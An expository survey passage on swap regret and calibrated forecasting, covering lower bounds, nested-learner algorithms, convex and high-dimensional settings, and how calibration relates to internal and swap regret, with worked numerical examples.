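Fair coin flips don't give a strong lower bound for swap regret, because a learner can play one action forever, which makes its swap regret equal to its external regret. Blum and Mansour point out that doing this can conflict with keeping losses low. Suppose the rounds are divided into $N$ equal blocks and every loss is a fair coin flip, except that in block $i$ action $i$ loses with a probability lower by $1/T$. Playing action $i$ in block $i$ minimizes the expected loss, although it saves only about one unit over the whole game. But in each block some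 other action will have done better by chance, and the swap regret of this optimal policy is of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$. Always playing the same action has swap regret of order only $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

Their lower bound therefore uses an adaptive adversary that forces the learner to vary its play. Half the actions have coin-flip losses and the other half always lose 0.5, except that once the learner has played any action $8T/N$ times, that action loses 1 in all later rounds. At most $N/8$ actions can reach this limit. A learner that keeps playing them suffers regret proportional to $T$, and one that avoids them has to spread its play over many actions. If it plays an action $n$ times, at least one of the coin-flip actions loses about $\sqrt n$ less than $n/2$ in those rounds. The learner plays a number of actions proportional to $N$ on the order of $T/N$ times each, so these differences add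 up to order $\sqrt{TN}$.

This falls short of the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$. The action with the best of about $N$ coin-flip sequences should beat the average by order $\sqrt{n\log N}$, but the adversary may have raised that action's loss to 1. Ito proves that this happens for only a few of the learner's actions, which recovers the missing factor and gives a swap regret of at least $2^{-11}\sqrt{TN\log N}$.

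The bounds match only under certain conditions. Ito's theorem requires at least $2^{64}$ actions and a $T$ between $4N\log N$ and $N^{3/2}/(256\log N)$, though he conjectures that the upper limit on $T$ is unnecessary. Blum and Mansour's bound allows $T$ up to $e^{N/288}/\sqrt N$, but that range is empty unless $N$ exceeds about 3,500. With only a handful of actions and a long horizon, neither theorem applies, and the only lower bound left is the one of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ that swap regret inherits from external regret. Under bandit feedback, Ito left open a gap between $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ and $N\sqrt T$, even where the theorems apply.

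All of these are worst-case bounds. When every player in a game runs a suitable version of the algorithms, the losses change slowly and predictably. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that each player's swap regret then grows only as a power of $\log T$.

Both lower bounds for swap regret apply to regret computed from the actions the learner draws, not from the probabilities $p_t(i)$. The difference is large when there are more actions than rounds. In the simplest construction by Blum and Mansour, once the learner plays an action, that action has loss 1 in every later round. If $T<N/2$, every learner has expected swap regret of at least $T/8$ on the drawn actions, or 0.125 per round. For swap regret computed from the probabilities, Peng and Rubinstein achieve any fixed regret per round after a number of rounds that grows only as a power of $\log N$.

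## Swap regret with very many actions

The swap-regret bound for $N$ copies of Hedge grows with $\sqrt N$, so it is useless when the number of actions is huge, as it is when each action is a whole strategy. In poker, for example, an action is a complete plan for what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets. Even 100 yes-or-no decisions give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible plans, and the bound guarantees nothing until more than $10^{30}$ rounds have passed. If the actions are points in a continuous set, such as prices or the parameters of a neural network, $N$ is infinite and there is no bound.

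External regret doesn't have this problem, because its bound depends on $N$ only through $\ln N$. With $2^{100}$ plans, Hedge brings external regret down to 0.1 per round after about 3,500 rounds. The single learner over replacements does the same for internal regret in about 7,000 rounds, but this guarantee means little, because uniform random play, which learns nothing, already has internal regret of at most $10^{-30}$ per round. With this many actions, only swap regret measures what the client would complain about.

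### Learners on nested time scales

Before 2023, every known algorithm for swap regret needed at least on the order of $N$ rounds. Blum and Mansour had asked whether fewer could be enough, and Peng and Rubinstein showed that they can. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently found nearly the same algorithm in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023).

The algorithm runs $d$ external-regret learners, each on a different time scale. For a whole number $M$, the game lasts $T=M^d$ rounds. The learner on level 0 uses $M$ distributions over the game, each for $T/M$ rounds. During each of these periods, a fresh learner on level 1 uses $M$ distributions, each for $T/M^2$ rounds. This continues down to level $d-1$, where the learner changes its distribution every round and a new learner takes over every $M$ rounds. Before changing its distribution, a learner updates on the average losses over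 the period it has just finished. In every round, the algorithm plays the uniform average of the $d$ current distributions.

With $M=10$ and $d=3$, the game has 1,000 rounds, and the distributions at levels 0, 1 and 2 change every 100 rounds, every 10 rounds and every round, respectively. In round 237, level 0 uses data from rounds 1 to 200, level 1 uses rounds 201 to 230, and level 2 uses rounds 231 to 236. Each level's distribution has weight 1/3.

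The average has low swap regret because each level does roughly as well as the best replacement rule applied to the level above it. Suppose level 0 holds a distribution for 100 rounds. A replacement rule turns it into another distribution that is also constant over those rounds, so the result can't lose less than the best single action for that period. The learner on level 1 restarts at the beginning of the period and has low external regret over it, so it loses little more than that action. Applying the rule to level 0 therefore saves little more than the difference between the losses of levels 0 and 1. Summed over all levels, these differences come to at most 1 per round, because losses lie between 0 and 1, and averaging over $d$ levels divides that total by $d$.

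To make this precise, let $A_i$ be the average loss per round on level $i$. Let $B_i$ be the average loss per round of someone who plays the best fixed action in each stretch of $M^{d-i}$ rounds, which is how long one learner on level $i$ runs. If $\delta$ is the external regret per round of a learner after $M$ updates, then $A_i\le B_i+\delta$. A replacement rule can save at most $A_i-B_{i+1}$ on level $i$, so

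$$\frac{R_{\text{swap}}}{T}\;\le\;\frac1d\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}(A_i-B_{i+1})\;\le\;\delta+\frac1d\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}(B_i-B_{i+1})\;=\;\delta+\frac{B_0-B_d}{d}\;\le\;\delta+\frac1d.$$

The bound gives the comparator more freedom than a real rule $F$ has, since it allows a different replacement for every level and every period, while $F$ must treat an action the same way throughout.

The learner never solves for a stationary distribution, and the number of actions enters the argument only through $\delta$. Dagan and colleagues emphasize that any external-regret learner can therefore be used, even one for infinitely many actions. They apply this to infinite action sets with finite Littlestone dimension $L$, a standard measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force an online learner to make. For such sets, swap regret falls to $\varepsilon$ per round after $(L/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds.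 Before their result, nobody knew whether no-swap-regret learning was possible for these sets.

### How many rounds this takes

If every level runs Hedge, then $\delta=\sqrt{\ln N/(2M)}$. To keep swap regret per round at or below $\varepsilon$, one can allot $\varepsilon/2$ to each of the two terms, which gives $d=2/\varepsilon$ and $M=2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$. The number of rounds is then

$$T=\left(\frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{2/\varepsilon}.$$

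Peng and Rubinstein have 16 instead of 2 in the numerator because they use a looser bound for Hedge. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, $T$ grows as a power of $\log N$, but the exponent is of order $1/\varepsilon$. The table compares this formula with $N\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$, the number of rounds required with $N$ copies of Hedge.

| Setting | $N$ copies of Hedge | Nested learners |
|---|---|---|
| $N=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $3.5\times10^{7}$ | $10^{1028}$ |
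| $N=2^{1000}$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $6\times10^{304}$ | $6\times10^{34}$ |

According to Dagan and colleagues, the nested learners have the better guarantee when $\varepsilon$ is well above $\ln\ln N/\ln N$, which is about 0.28 for a thousand actions and 0.01 for $2^{1000}$. For a thousand actions and high precision, the older method is the only sensible choice. For plans with a thousand yes-or-no decisions, the nested learners need fewer rounds by a factor of $10^{270}$, but they still need $6\times10^{34}$, far more than anyone could play. Dividing $\varepsilon$ unevenly between the two terms, with $d=5$, lowers the figure to about $5\times10^{25}$, which is still too many. A regret of 0.25 is also a quarter of the largest possible loss. These guarantees are for the worst case, so the algorithm may do better on ordinary data, but they don't support using it as it stands on problems of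 this size.

The work per round is less of an obstacle. With an explicit list of actions, the nested learners need on the order of $N$ steps per round on average and don't have to solve a linear system. In a tree-form game, where a player makes decisions one after another, the learner doesn't have to list its plans. Peng and Rubinstein use the fact that the Hedge weight of a plan is the exponential of a sum over the tree. This lets the learner compute the total weight of all plans in each branch from the leaves upwards, then draw its decisions one at a time from the root down. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, though the degree of the polynomial grows with $1/\varepsilon$.

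Under bandit feedback, a variant by Dagan and colleagues needs $N(\log N/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this is $N$ times a power of $\log N$, whereas earlier algorithms needed about $N^2$ rounds. Some dependence on $N$ is unavoidable in this setting, since even achieving low external regret takes on the order of $N$ rounds.

### Why the exponential cost is unavoidable

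No algorithm can guarantee swap regret $\varepsilon$ within a number of rounds polynomial in both $\log N$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Both 2023 papers prove this for an oblivious adversary and for swap regret computed from the learner's probabilities, a case that Blum and Mansour's lower bound doesn't cover.

The adversary that Dagan and colleagues construct offers the learner options that are slightly better than its current one but last only half as long. For example, in a game of eight rounds, the adversary uses a binary tree with eight leaves, one for each round. In round $t$, it draws one of the four vertices on the path from the root to leaf $t$, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in that order. The action belonging to that vertex has loss 0, and all other actions have loss 1.

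The root's action then has an expected loss of 0.9 in every round. Its left child's action has an expected loss of 0.8 in rounds 1 to 4, but the path then leaves that child and its loss is always 1. A learner that plays the root in rounds 1 to 4 therefore has regret relative to the left child. It can cancel this regret by continuing to play the root in rounds 5 to 8, because replacing the root with its left child would lower the expected loss by 0.1 per round in the first half and raise it by 0.1 per round in the second.

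To prevent this, the adversary gives each vertex two actions. Halfway through a vertex's time on the path, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether the vertex's chance of loss 0 moves from one action to the other. If it moves at the root, playing the root's old action in rounds 5 to 8 brings no benefit, and the regret from the first half remains. The learner can't know during the first half whether this will happen. Playing only leaves doesn't help either, because each leaf is on the path for a single round, and in hindsight a replacement rule can send the leaf's action to whichever action had loss 0 in that round.

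In a long game, this adversary forces swap regret of at least $T$ divided by a power of $\log T$ if there are at least four times as many actions as rounds. With fewer actions, each leaf stays on the path for many rounds, and random differences between its two actions produce regret of about $\sqrt{NT}$.

Peng and Rubinstein use a similar tree, in which the adversary sometimes skips the rest of a branch at random, and prove a sharper bound. The swap regret is at least of order

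$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\log T},\;\sqrt{N^{1-o(1)}\,T}\right\},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $N$ grows. To get the regret per round down to $\varepsilon$, then, either $\log T$ must be at least of order $1/\varepsilon$, or $T$ must be nearly of order $N/\varepsilon^2$. The learner pays exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$ or almost linearly in $N$. What remains open is whether $\log N$ really has to be raised to a power of order $1/\varepsilon$, since the lower bound is only exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't multiply that exponent by $\log\log N$.

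### Convex losses on an interval

The adversary in these lower bounds can give every action a loss unrelated to the others, but losses are often more regular. In *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) study a learner that picks a number between 0 and 1 and faces convex losses that change by at most $r$ when the action moves by $r$. They achieve expected swap regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

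The obvious approach is to allow only $m$ evenly spaced actions and run a standard swap-regret algorithm on them. Rounding to this grid adds up to about $T/m$ regret, and the swap regret on $m$ actions is about $\sqrt{Tm}$. These are equal at $m=T^{1/3}$, which gives a total of about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the new algorithm.

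For external regret, convex losses are no harder than linear ones, because the learner can replace each loss with its tangent at the point it played. This fails for swap regret because the learner has to randomize, and the tangent then depends on which point it drew.

Hu and colleagues start from an easier game, in which the learner is told the probability distribution of the next loss before it acts. The minimax theorem guarantees that the best achievable regret is the same in both games. In the easier one, the learner can play the grid point with the lowest expected loss, but no fixed grid works well in every case:

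- If the loss is always $|p-v|$ and $v$ lies midway between two grid points, the learner loses $1/(2m)$ in every round. To keep the total near $\sqrt T$, the grid needs about $\sqrt T$ points.
- If the loss is $|p-b|$ or $|p-(b+\tfrac12)|$ with almost equal probability, chance alone often makes $b+\tfrac12$ the better action in hindsight. When the adversary does this at many grid points $b$, each one accounts for about $T/m$ rounds and contributes a regret of about $\sqrt{T/m}$. The total is $\sqrt{Tm}$, so $m$ has to be small.

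The solution is to choose the grid separately in each round, using a fine grid when the location of the best action is nearly certain and a coarse one when it is widely spread. The spacing doubles from one grid to the next, so about $\log T$ grids are enough. A final step removes the assumption that the learner knows the distribution and yields an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $T$.

The rate is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. If a fair coin flip sets $y$ to 0 or 1 each round and the loss is $|p-y|$, every action has an expected loss of 1/2, but in hindsight either $p=0$ or $p=1$ will have done better by order $\sqrt T$. Faster rates are possible for losses with enough curvature, such as squared error, for which Hu and colleagues credit earlier work with a rate of about $T^{1/3}$.

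### Strategies with many dimensions

A grid of fixed spacing in $d$ dimensions has a number of points exponential in $d$, so success on an interval doesn't carry over to large strategy sets. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove that every online learner needs a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to reach some regret level that shrinks only polynomially with $d$. This holds even for tree-form games, where the losses are linear in a suitable description of the strategy and the adversary can't choose the loss of each plan freely. No learner can therefore guarantee a regret per round of $\text{poly}(d)/T^c$ with a constant $c>0$. The nested learners don't contradict this, because their regret per round falls only about as fast as $1/\log T$. It is still unknown whether some method other than learning can efficiently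 compute the correlated equilibria of tree-form games.

The same obstacle affects combinatorial bandits, in which the learner chooses a structured object, such as a path through a network, and sees only its total loss. Tree-form strategies with linear losses are one family of such objects. The lower bound still applies in the bandit setting because a learner can't do better by seeing less.

Restricting the deviations avoids this problem. Suppose the learner plays a point $p_t$ in a convex set $P$ of dimension $d$, and the losses are linear. Linear swap regret allows only rules of the form $\phi(p)=Mp+a$ that map $P$ into itself, where $M$ is a matrix and $a$ is a vector. If $P$ is the set of distributions over $N$ actions, linear swap regret is the same as ordinary swap regret. On other sets, it is a weaker standard.

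*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose linear swap regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. The earlier efficient algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues had a bound of order $d^4\sqrt T$. The number of rounds that guarantees average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore falls from order $d^8/\varepsilon^2$ to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of a million for $d=10$, ignoring constants.

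The loss after a linear edit depends only on the losses and on the products of each loss coordinate with each play coordinate, so the learner keeps a running total of these quantities. It steers their average towards the set of averages that would result from always playing the best response to the current loss, since no linear edit could improve on such play. In each round, the learner solves a zero-sum game to find a point whose new error can't reinforce the accumulated error. The total error then grows only as $\sqrt T$, for the same geometric reason as in regret matching. To get the factor $d$, the learner first changes coordinates so that the set of allowed plays is well rounded. This one-time step takes polynomial time if the set is described by an explicit list of linear inequalities, but it can require much more computation if the learner can only query the set through an optimization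 routine.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for some sets, once $T$ is at least of order $d^4$. Their adversary gives the learner two problems at once. One forces the learner either to suffer high regret or to spread its play over about $d$ different corners. In the other, the comparator can choose a separate response in each of $d$ coordinates for each of those corners. A rough count explains the rate. If each round's loss falls on one random coordinate with a random sign, each of the $d^2$ combinations of corner and coordinate occurs in about $T/d^2$ rounds. The comparator saves about $\sqrt T/d$ by chance on each combination, or about $d\sqrt T$ in total.

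Linear deviations make the problem tractable, but they do not capture mistakes that depend on combinations of decisions. Suppose a strategy consists of two decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and the learner plays each of the four combinations in a quarter of the rounds. Only the first decision affects the loss, which is 1 if that decision is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The correct first decision is 1 when the learner's two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. The learner is therefore wrong half the time and loses 0.5 per round. A replacement rule based on both decisions could reduce the loss to 0, so the swap regret is $T/2$. A linear rule can only change the first decision to $a+bx_1+cx_2$, which gives an average loss of 0.5 for any allowed coefficients, so the linear swap regret is 0.

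A quadratic rule does detect the mistake, since $1-x_1-x_2+2x_1x_2$ is the correct decision in all four cases. Anagnostides and colleagues extend their algorithm to richer sets of deviations, including polynomials of any fixed degree, as long as the number of coefficients stays polynomial in $d$. But if the correct decision depended in the same way on whether the sum of $n$ decisions is even or odd, the rule would need degree $n$ and exponentially many coefficients.

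Nonlinear deviations also require the learner to play a probability distribution over points of $P$. If it had to choose a single point each round, keeping regret low would be computationally intractable even for quadratic deviations. The zero-sum game that the learner solves each round is linear in the distribution but not in the point, and the minimax theorem requires that linearity. It is still unclear when the learner can solve this game efficiently with only an optimization routine for $P$.

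## Calibrated forecasts and internal regret

Internal regret grew out of work on weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces a chance of rain every evening is choosing among actions. If she has no internal regret under a suitable loss, her forecasts are calibrated. Conversely, anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no swap regret.

### What calibration requires

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains calibration with forecasts of rain. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and the same holds for every other forecast value. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) cites Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits as an example of poor calibration. The optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65 percent, but only 15 percent of those scenarios came true.

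Let $y_t$ be 1 if it rains on day $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_t$ be the forecast. If the forecaster announced the value $q$ on $n(q)$ days, and it rained on a fraction $\bar y(q)$ of them, the calibration error is

$$\text{Cal}=\sum_q n(q)\,\bigl|\bar y(q)-q\bigr|.$$

A forecaster is calibrated if this total grows more slowly than $T$. If the forecast is 0.3 on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them, those days add $100\times|0.5-0.3|=20$ to the total.

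The grouping by forecast value makes the criterion demanding. Matching the average forecast to the average outcome is easy, as Perchet (2018) remarks in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, because a forecaster can just announce yesterday's weather. But if rainy and dry days alternate, she announces a 100 percent chance of rain before every dry day and 0 percent before every rainy one, so her calibration error is about $T$, the largest possible.

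### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

Dawid studied Bayesian forecasters, who start from a prior distribution over all possible weather sequences and announce the conditional probability of rain given the past. He proved that such a forecaster's prior assigns probability 1 to her being calibrated. If the temperature exceeds her median forecast on 80 percent of days, she must therefore attribute this to chance, however long the record, and she can't correct her forecasts without abandoning the prior. This conflict between her prior and the record would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every sequence, but Dawid left open whether one exists.

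Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in one page. He lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast $q$ is at most 1/2, it rains with probability $q+\tfrac12$, and otherwise with probability $1-q$. After a forecast of 0.3 it then rains on about 80 percent of days, and after 0.7 on about 30 percent. No value of $q$ equals the resulting frequency, so any forecast repeated often is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the prior and applies to any rule that computes a definite forecast from the past.

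A simpler, deterministic adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule, the Bayesian forecast for a coin of unknown bias, announces $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

It never rains after a forecast of 1/2 and always rains after a lower one, so the calibration error is more than $T/2$. The weather alternates, but a forecaster who switched to predicting the alternation would face a different sequence. This adversary causes an error of at least 1/2 per day against any deterministic rule, because each forecast is at least 1/2 away from the outcome that follows it.

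The forecasts in the table approach 1/2, and it rains on half of the days. This would count as success under Foster and Hart's smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather. If it rains on 10 of the 200 days with forecast 30.01 percent and on 80 of the 100 days with forecast 29.99 percent, the pooled frequency is exactly 30 percent. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration, even if the adversary sees each forecast before acting. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) avoids randomization differently, by letting the forecaster announce intervals.

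However, smooth calibration is less useful to someone who acts on the exact forecast. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 would carry it on every dry day in the table and on none of the rainy days.

### Why randomization helps

The adversary has to know on which side of 1/2 the forecast will fall. It can't know this if the forecaster draws her forecast at random and it has to choose the weather without seeing the draw. Suppose she announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. Even if the adversary knows these probabilities, it can't bring rain after only one of the values, so in the long run the frequency of rain is the same after both. If it rains on half of the days, she is off by only 0.01. If it rains more often, she can move both values up.

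Foster and Vohra give a general proof based on the minimax theorem. If the adversary had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomization, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain for the next day, given the past, and announce the nearest value on a grid. On days with the same forecast, the true chances would all be close to that forecast, and by the law of large numbers the frequency of rain would be too. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomize in a finite zero-sum game can guarantee as much moving first as moving second. Some randomized forecaster therefore does equally well without knowing the adversary's strategy, though the proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute the forecasts.

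### Calibration from internal regret

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra were the first to show that calibration is possible, using an argument based on regret. Perchet (2018) presents Sylvain Sorin's shorter version of the argument in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*.

The forecaster picks each forecast from the grid $0, 1/m, 2/m,\dots,1$. Each grid point is an action, and the loss of action $q$ on day $t$ is the squared error $(y_t-q)^2$. Once she knows the weather, she can calculate the loss of every grid point, so she has full information and can run any algorithm for minimizing internal regret.

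Suppose that, on all the days when she announced $q$, she had announced another grid point $r$ instead. Her total loss would have been lower by

$$\sum_{t:\,q_t=q}\bigl[(y_t-q)^2-(y_t-r)^2\bigr]=n(q)\Bigl[\bigl(\bar y(q)-q\bigr)^2-\bigl(\bar y(q)-r\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The two sides are equal because the $y_t^2$ terms cancel and the rest is linear in $y_t$, so only the average outcome matters. The left side is the regret for replacing $q$ with $r$. If the forecaster has no internal regret, this quantity can't grow in proportion to $T$. So if she announces $q$ on a fraction of days that doesn't shrink to zero, the observed frequency on those days must eventually be at least as close to $q$ as to any other grid point, apart from an error that vanishes with time. Since the grid points are $1/m$ apart, the frequency is then within $1/(2m)$ of the forecast, again apart from a vanishing error.

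In the example with forecast 0.3 and rain on 50 of 100 days, the squared error is 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.09 on each dry day, for a total of 29. A forecast of 0.5 would have had a squared error of 0.25 every day, for a total of 25. The regret is therefore 4, which matches the formula's $100\times(0.2^2-0^2)$. An algorithm that controls internal regret would move away from 0.3. But if it had rained on 33 days and the grid consisted of multiples of 0.1, the regret would be zero, since 0.33 is closer to 0.3 than to any other grid point. The forecaster would need a finer grid to remove the remaining error of 0.03.

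Calibration depends on the forecasts she actually announced, so the regret must be low for the actions she drew, not just for their probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell's stationary version of regret matching has this property, so applying it to the grid yields a calibrated forecaster. The construction also extends to more than two kinds of weather. The outcomes are then unit vectors, the forecasts are probability distributions, and the loss is the squared distance between them.

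### Swap regret from calibration

Conversely, suppose that a decision maker receives calibrated forecasts and always chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were true. Her loss $\ell(a,y)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on her action $a$ and the weather $y$. If the chance of rain were $x$, her expected loss would be

$$L(a,x)=x\,\ell(a,1)+(1-x)\,\ell(a,0).$$

After forecast $q$ she plays the action $a(q)$ that minimizes $L(a,q)$. Now apply any replacement rule $F$ to her actions. Grouping the days by forecast, the reduction in her total loss is

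$$\sum_q n(q)\Bigl[L\bigl(a(q),\bar y(q)\bigr)-L\bigl(F(a(q)),\bar y(q)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

If $\bar y(q)$ were equal to $q$, no bracket could be positive, because $a(q)$ is the best action at $q$. If the two differ, each of the losses in the bracket changes by at most $|\bar y(q)-q|$, so the bracket is at most $2|\bar y(q)-q|$. Adding up gives

$$R_{\text{swap}}\le 2\,\text{Cal}.$$

The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what the decision maker cares about.

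*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an event planner who earns \$100 from a picnic on a dry day, loses \$900 if it rains, and gets nothing if she cancels. She holds the picnic if the chance of rain is below 10 percent. Suppose the forecast is 5 percent on 100 days. If it rains on 5 of them, she earns \$5,000. If it rains on 15, she loses \$5,000, and replacing "hold" with "cancel" on all 100 days would have avoided the loss. Her best and worst results on a single day differ by \$1,000, so her regret is 5 in units of that difference. The calibration error is 10, so the bound on her regret is 20.

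Forecasts are calibrated if and only if every possible user who best responds to them has no swap regret, since a user whose loss is the squared error would have swap regret under any miscalibration. Foster and Vohra (1997) proved that if all the players of a game best respond to calibrated forecasts of each other's actions, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

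Dawid noted that a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare this forecaster with a perfect one when rainy and dry days alternate. The table adds a third forecaster, from Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper, who is slightly miscalibrated but knows the pattern.

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
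|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average squared error. On the days with forecast $q$ it splits into two parts,

$$\bigl(\bar y(q)-q\bigr)^2+\bar y(q)\bigl(1-\bar y(q)\bigr).$$

The first part is the calibration score, which here uses squared instead of absolute errors. The second is the refinement score, which is low if the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. In the example with 100 days, the squared error of 0.29 per day consists of 0.04 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement, and internal regret measures only the calibration part.

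With the constant forecast of 50 percent, the event planner cancels every picnic. Her swap regret is zero, because holding them all would have cost her \$400 per day on average. With the perfect forecast, she would have earned \$100 on every dry day. Swap regret doesn't count these missed earnings, because a replacement rule depends only on her action, which was the same every day.

A stricter standard requires calibration on subsets of days, such as the odd days or the days after rain. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can still eventually pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer could carry out. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni.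 Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and is very likely to pass someone who announces the true probabilities. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it by randomizing, with the same high probability on every sequence.

Foster and Hart conclude that one should identify experts by their Brier scores, because anyone can achieve a low calibration score. They also give a deterministic procedure that turns an existing forecaster's forecasts into new ones whose Brier score is, in the long run, no higher than the original refinement score. The new forecasts needn't be calibrated, but a randomized procedure can achieve the same bound with calibrated forecasts.

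### How fast the error can fall

The classical guarantee for calibration error is of order $T^{2/3}$. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, attributes the exponent to the same trade-off as for convex losses on a fixed grid. With $m$ grid points, rounding contributes about $T/m$, and controlling the errors at all the points at once contributes about $\sqrt{mT}$.

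Swap regret leads to the same exponent. If any number may replace a forecast, the best replacement for $q$ is $\bar y(q)$, so the swap regret under squared error is $\sum_q n(q)(\bar y(q)-q)^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\text{Cal}\le\sqrt{T\,R_{\text{swap}}}.$$

In the example, this is $\sqrt{100\times4}=20$, which equals the calibration error. Hu and colleagues credit earlier work with a swap-regret rate of about $T^{1/3}$ for squared error, which therefore gives a calibration error of about $T^{2/3}$.

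Nobody improved on this exponent for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by a small unspecified amount. The proof uses a version of a game that Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant introduced in 2021 to prove lower bounds. The game is played on a row of empty cells, which stand for ranges of forecast values. In each turn one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. Before doing so, the labeler may erase minus signs to the left of the cell and plus signs to its right. The pointer wants many signs left at the end, and the labeler wants few.

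A plus means it has rained too often after forecasts in that range. If the chance of rain is lower on a later day, the forecaster can repeat the old forecast to bring down the frequency of rain after it, so a turn further to the left can erase a plus. The signs that remain represent errors the forecaster had no opportunity to cancel. A labeler who keeps the number of remaining signs low can therefore be turned into a forecaster with low calibration error.

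Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for the labeler and the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, that lowers the error from 10,000 to about 9,500. Their proof uses the minimax theorem and doesn't yield an efficient algorithm. Zhang gives an efficient algorithm with an unspecified exponent below 2/3. Its running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is polynomial but means more than $10^{21}$ steps for a million forecasts.

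The lower bounds are much smaller. Fair coin flips force an error of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 for a million forecasts. Qiao and Valiant raised the exponent from 0.5 to 0.528, and the 2024 paper raised it to 0.54389, which gives an error of about 1,800 for the same million forecasts. This last bound holds even if the adversary is oblivious. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

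### Measuring calibration by its effect on decisions

The calibration error counts every deviation, whether or not it affects anyone's decision. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) give an example in which the forecast is 0.4 on half of the days, when the true frequency of rain is 0.2, and 0.6 on the other half, when it is 0.8. The error is 0.2 per day. But someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 0.5 would make the same choices with the correct numbers, so the miscalibration does not make her worse off.

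They propose to measure the loss directly, by how much better a given user would have done per day if every forecast $q$ had been replaced by the observed frequency $\bar y(q)$. The Calibration Decision Loss, or CDL, is the largest such improvement over all users whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. In the example, the CDL isn't zero, because a user who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 0.3 or higher would react differently to 0.4 and 0.2.

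CDL bounds the swap regret per day of every user who trusts the forecasts, because its comparison is at least as demanding as the one in swap regret. A replacement rule must make the same change on every day with the same action, while correcting the forecasts can change the action after one forecast but not after another that had led to the same action. Hu and Wu show that CDL lies between $E^2$ and $2E$, where $E=\text{Cal}/T$ is the calibration error per day.

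It can be close to the lower end. Suppose a forecaster uses the 100 values 0, 0.01, ..., 0.99 equally often, and the frequency of rain is always 0.01 higher than the forecast. Then $E$ is 0.01. A user with two actions is misled only if her threshold lies between a forecast and the corresponding frequency, which happens for a single forecast value, on 1 percent of the days. She loses at most 0.02 on each of those days, so her average loss over all days is at most 0.0002 per day. A user with more actions has more thresholds, but a wrong choice at each one loses her less, and the same bound holds.

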